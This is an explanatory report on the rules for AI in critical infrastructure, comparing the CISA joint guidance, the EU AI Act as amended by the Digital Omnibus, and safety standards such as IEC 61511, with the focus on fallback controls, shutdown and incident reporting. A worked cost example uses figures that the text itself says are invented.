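As of late 2026, there is plenty of official advice on putting an AI in charge of a plant, but few binding rules written specifically for it. The most detailed advice is voluntary. The European Union (EU) has a binding law, but its main requirements for AI in infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. The engineering standards for protective equipment are strict, but they were written for conventional software rather than learned models.

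### Joint guidance without numbers

In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security centre, along with seven partner agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

The agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for using it, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. Their existing safety procedures and incident plans should also cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it. At the water works, the mechanism could return control to the ordinary chlorine loop when the difference between measured and expected chlorine exceeds a set maximum. The incident plan would specify who makes the switch if the mechanism fails.

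To monitor AI, operators should list all AI components and whatever depends on them, and log the components' inputs and outputs. This may be difficult at older plants. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to defending such systems against intruders, notes that they often have minimal logging. A utility may need new equipment just to record its AI's inputs and outputs.

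The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, and they consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions. But they warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A person in the loop therefore helps most by approving actions before the AI takes them, because people are slow to take over afterwards.

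Another recommendation is to send data from the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits an advisory tool such as Genie, the California ISO's assistant for outage requests. Operators can't fully follow the recommendation with closed-loop AI that runs outside the plant, because its commands have to enter the network.

The advice on vendors may be the most useful part of the guidance for small utilities, which mostly buy products with AI already built in. It recommends that they ask what AI a product contains, whether it works without the vendor's cloud, and when the operator can switch the AI features off. The vendor should also warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The guidance is not binding, but a utility can make these points binding on the vendor by writing them into its contract.

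The guidance is explicitly voluntary and sets no detection time, error rate or interval between tests. Its only performance targets are in a fictional example, where an AI is supposed to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its testing section describes how to test the AI, first on test equipment and then on more realistic systems, but not how to test the fallback. A utility could follow that section closely even if its fallback were an old chlorine control loop that nobody had run for two years.

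### Which AI the European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether these requirements apply to an AI at a waterworks therefore depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component.

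In July 2026 the EU changed that definition through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, as well as components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, but Article 6(1b) brings back any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

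A vendor that sells a chlorine controller as a way to save chemicals might claim the exclusion for optimisation, but Article 6(1b) seems to bring the controller back under the rules because a malfunction could put too much chlorine in a town's water. An AI that schedules pumps to save electricity is probably outside the rules if the worst it can do is wear out the pumps, because Article 6(1b) does not mention property. An optimiser that leaves the fire brigade without a water reserve is harder to classify because it harms people only if there is a fire.

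Recital 55 of the original Act complicates this reading. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding. This one describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or the infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A pressure monitor fits that description, but a controller that runs the pumps may not, even though it can do more damage. The amended definition suggests that such a controller is a safety component, and a court may eventually have to decide.

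For AI in products such as aircraft, trains and cars, the Act leaves most requirements to the laws of each sector. An AI that manages traffic signals can therefore come under Annex III, while an AI that drives a car comes mainly under vehicle law. The Omnibus also took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

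### Stopping the AI, backing it up and reporting failures

The Omnibus did not change Articles 14 and 15, which are the most relevant to a fallback. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell a system under their own name, to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

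Stopping the AI works well for a chlorine pump, which can return to its ordinary control loop. It is not enough for a power grid, because the safe state in Article 14 refers to the AI system, and something else must still run the grid after the AI stops. Article 14 also sets no limit on how long a person may take to step in.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and states that robustness may be achieved through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore one permitted way to comply, and a provider could argue that its system is resilient enough without one. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* gives a more specific design example, a mechanism that safely interrupts the AI when it detects certain anomalies or when operation leaves predetermined boundaries. This mechanism is close to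 the switching rule in a Simplex design, but the recital doesn't require it either.

Supervisors may still come to expect backups in practice. AESIA, the Spanish authority that supervises AI, devotes a section of its *Robustness guideline* to redundancy and backup plans. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, AI that meets certain conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, and the Omnibus has now repeated this rule in the AI Act itself. The rule doesn't cover robustness, though vendors could misread it as doing so. For example, a controller can be secure against intruders and still respond badly to a fouled sensor.

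The Act also requires high-risk AI to record events automatically, and the organisations that use it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough for a fault that is noticed quickly, such as a chlorine overdose, but may be too short for one that develops slowly. At ERCOT, where no AI was involved, some bad data went unnoticed for over six months. A utility that deleted its logs after six months could lose the record of how such a fault began before discovering it.

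Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* shows that providers must report such a disruption within two days. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the other deadlines, which are 10 days if the AI may have caused a death and 15 days in most other cases.

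The two-day deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, so a provider that takes four months to notice a drifting model and reports it the next day has still complied. The word "irreversible" may also exclude many disruptions. Spain's grid was running again within a day of the 2025 blackout, which did not involve AI. If an AI caused a similar blackout, a provider might argue that the disruption was reversible, although deaths or serious damage would make it reportable anyway.

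Many infrastructure incidents may be reported outside Article 73 of the AI Act. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires operators in many of these sectors to report incidents. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would limit AI Act reports in such sectors to violations of fundamental rights, and other incidents would go through the sector's own channels. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but if the same model fails at a water company and then at a power company, the reports may go to two different authorities, and someone would have to compare them to see that the cause was the same.

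### When the European rules apply

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for AI in infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are still missing. Providers might then have to show that a system is "as resilient as possible" without an agreed method for doing so.

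The start date for incident reports is less clear. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The postponement covers a different chapter of the Act, but that chapter contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Until that rule applies, Article 73 probably won't cover any infrastructure systems as high-risk.

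Systems already in service before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. According to Legal 500, this is assessed by type and model, so new units of an existing model may also be exempt. The exemption matters more for infrastructure than for office software because operational equipment often stays in use for decades, according to CISA's zero-trust guide. A controller installed in November 2027 could legally run into the 2040s without meeting Article 14 or 15. Engineers would probably retrain its model several times in that period, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change.

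### Safety standards and learned components

Protective equipment such as a reactor's pressure trip has to meet standards much more specific than the AI Act, but these standards are a poor fit for learned models. CISA and its partners list the lack of AI standards for operational technology as a problem, because existing ones mostly suit office and business systems. They also warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. The standards they recommend, from the European institute ETSI, are about cybersecurity. These can help keep an intruder out of a chlorine controller, but a utility also needs to know how often the controller will get the dose wrong by itself.

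IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions, offers AI little encouragement. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in any function above the lowest integrity level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report that two international standards bodies published in 2024, deals with learned models more directly. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- For the first, engineers can apply existing safety standards.
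- For the second, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and suitable methods for checking them.
- For the third, no such set of methods is known.

A small network with few inputs, whose behaviour an optimisation program can check completely, might belong in one of the first two. A language model that dispatches power stations would be hard to place anywhere but the third. The report also considers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls, where the AI cannot command the protective layer. The report describes methods but sets no requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

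In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published considerations for AI, in which the care required depends on how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. In aviation, the FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which is harder to assure. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, starting with machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. None of these documents gives general permission for a learned model to replace a proven safety system.

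On the North American grid, NERC's reliability standards are mandatory and apply to a utility whatever software it uses. The utility is responsible if an AI's action violates one. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations can inform a utility's choice of fallback, but it is not a mandatory standard.

### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals would add to these rules. Rana and colleagues, writing in the journal *Smart Cities*, propose AAIGF-E, a framework of 111 controls for AI in the electricity sector. Controls written for one sector can be more concrete than the AI Act. But the number of controls is a poor measure of protection, since a utility could meet 110 of them and still fail because its backup shares a sensor with the AI. A good trial would apply the framework to a working control room and check whether this reveals weaknesses that the utility's existing safety reviews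 missed.

In their agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues address American federal and state governments as well as companies. They want safeguards in place before AI is so embedded that removing or fixing it becomes prohibitively expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to repeat this pattern with more at stake.

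The comparison works well for cost. Keeping an old chlorine loop working is cheap while its pump, wiring and experienced staff are still there, but rebuilding it ten years later would be a major project. The comparison is less helpful for choosing safeguards, because defences against intruders don't stop a model from drifting. The agenda draws on established ways of managing risky technology, some with long records elsewhere, but it is untested as a programme for AI because it appeared only on 3 December 2026.

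The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It calls for making operational resilience a central aim of American policy on AI security. It deals mainly with attackers who use AI, but a waterworks that can run for a day without its networks is also better prepared for a faulty AI.

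### Four questions for any set of rules

The table compares the joint guidance and the AI Act with IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for protective systems. For someone planning a fallback, it shows whether a backup must exist, whether anyone must test it, how quickly a fault must be detected and who checks.

| Question | Joint guidance (2025) | EU AI Act (infrastructure, from December 2027) | IEC 61511 |
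|---|---|---|---|
| Must a backup exist? | Recommended for every AI-enabled process | Optional, though people must be able to stop the AI | A protective function is required where the risk analysis calls for one |
| Must it be tested? | Tests described for the AI, not for the fallback | The AI must be tested before sale; no separate test of a backup | Yes, at planned intervals throughout its service |
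| How fast must a fault be detected? | No figure | No figure; two days to report a serious disruption once known | In time for the protection to act before harm, with the figure set for each plant |
| Who checks? | The operator | The provider itself, with national authorities able to inspect | Assessors who include someone outside the design team |

Self-assessment in the AI Act column means that for most Annex III systems, including those for infrastructure, the provider declares that its own product complies, and no outside body has to examine it first. The provider also tests the AI before knowing every plant that will use it, so it can't test, for example, whether the valve at a particular water works closes in 20 seconds or 30.

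IEC 61511 gives the best answers, although it is the only one of the three not written with AI in mind. It can because it addresses a narrower problem, in which engineers have identified a hazard and can specify a protective action. It has no guidance on how a grid operator could maintain the power supply after switching off a dispatch AI. But its method for setting the required response speed would also work for backup controllers. A regulator could ask a utility to show, for each serious malfunction, that detection, decision, switching and the fallback's own action together take less time than the malfunction takes to cause harm.

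In the chlorine example, the water works would submit evidence that it can respond in 20 minutes, within the 30 available, including measurements of the valve and records of how long operators took in drills. The plan would fail if the analyser were at the tank outlet, even though the plant could still satisfy every fallback recommendation in the joint guidance.

### Binding rules or sector design?

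The main argument for binding rules is that a backup often protects people other than those who pay for it. Suppose a backup costs a utility 200,000 euros a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If a failure would cost the utility 2 million euros and the town 30 million, the backup saves the utility an average of 36,000 euros a year and the town 540,000. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic for a service on which a whole town depends.

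yearly benefit to the utility = 0.018 × 2 million = 36,000 euros

yearly benefit to everyone = 0.018 × 32 million = 576,000 euros

The backup is worth nearly three times its cost, but the utility loses money by installing it unless the town can make the utility pay for the damage. Voluntary guidance can't change that, so it helps mostly where a utility already wants a backup and needs to know how to build one.

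Binding rules also have to be enforced. According to Red Eléctrica, some Spanish power stations were required to help control the voltage in 2025 and failed to do so. If that is right, the grid's required backup had a weakness that was discovered during the emergency.

Critics of detailed rules counter that they are burdensome and soon go out of date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. A commentary in SC Media, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, favors flexible thresholds based on outcomes because rigid checklists soon become obsolete. Conventional automation in Spain again provides an example, since a rule change that would have let wind and solar plants help control voltage was long delayed.

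Infrastructure also varies too much for one set of numerical limits. A detection time short enough for the simulated microgrid, which could leave its voltage range in under half a second, would be far stricter than the chlorine tank needs. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) therefore propose four modes of human oversight, matched to sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. They also warn that AI built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures, so a sector's rules should not be based only on how its AI performs in normal operation.

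These objections are strong against a law that prescribes a particular design or a single detection time, but much weaker against a duty to have a fallback that demonstrably works in time, with each sector's regulator setting the time limits. Such a duty would still cost money, and small utilities might need shared engineers or public funding to meet it. It could also become a paperwork exercise if utilities wrote their own test reports and no inspector visited. An inspector would learn more by picking the day, asking staff to disconnect the AI and timing the switch to the fallback than by reading another declaration of conformity. At a plant where even a planned switch is risky, the first test would have to take place on a simulator.
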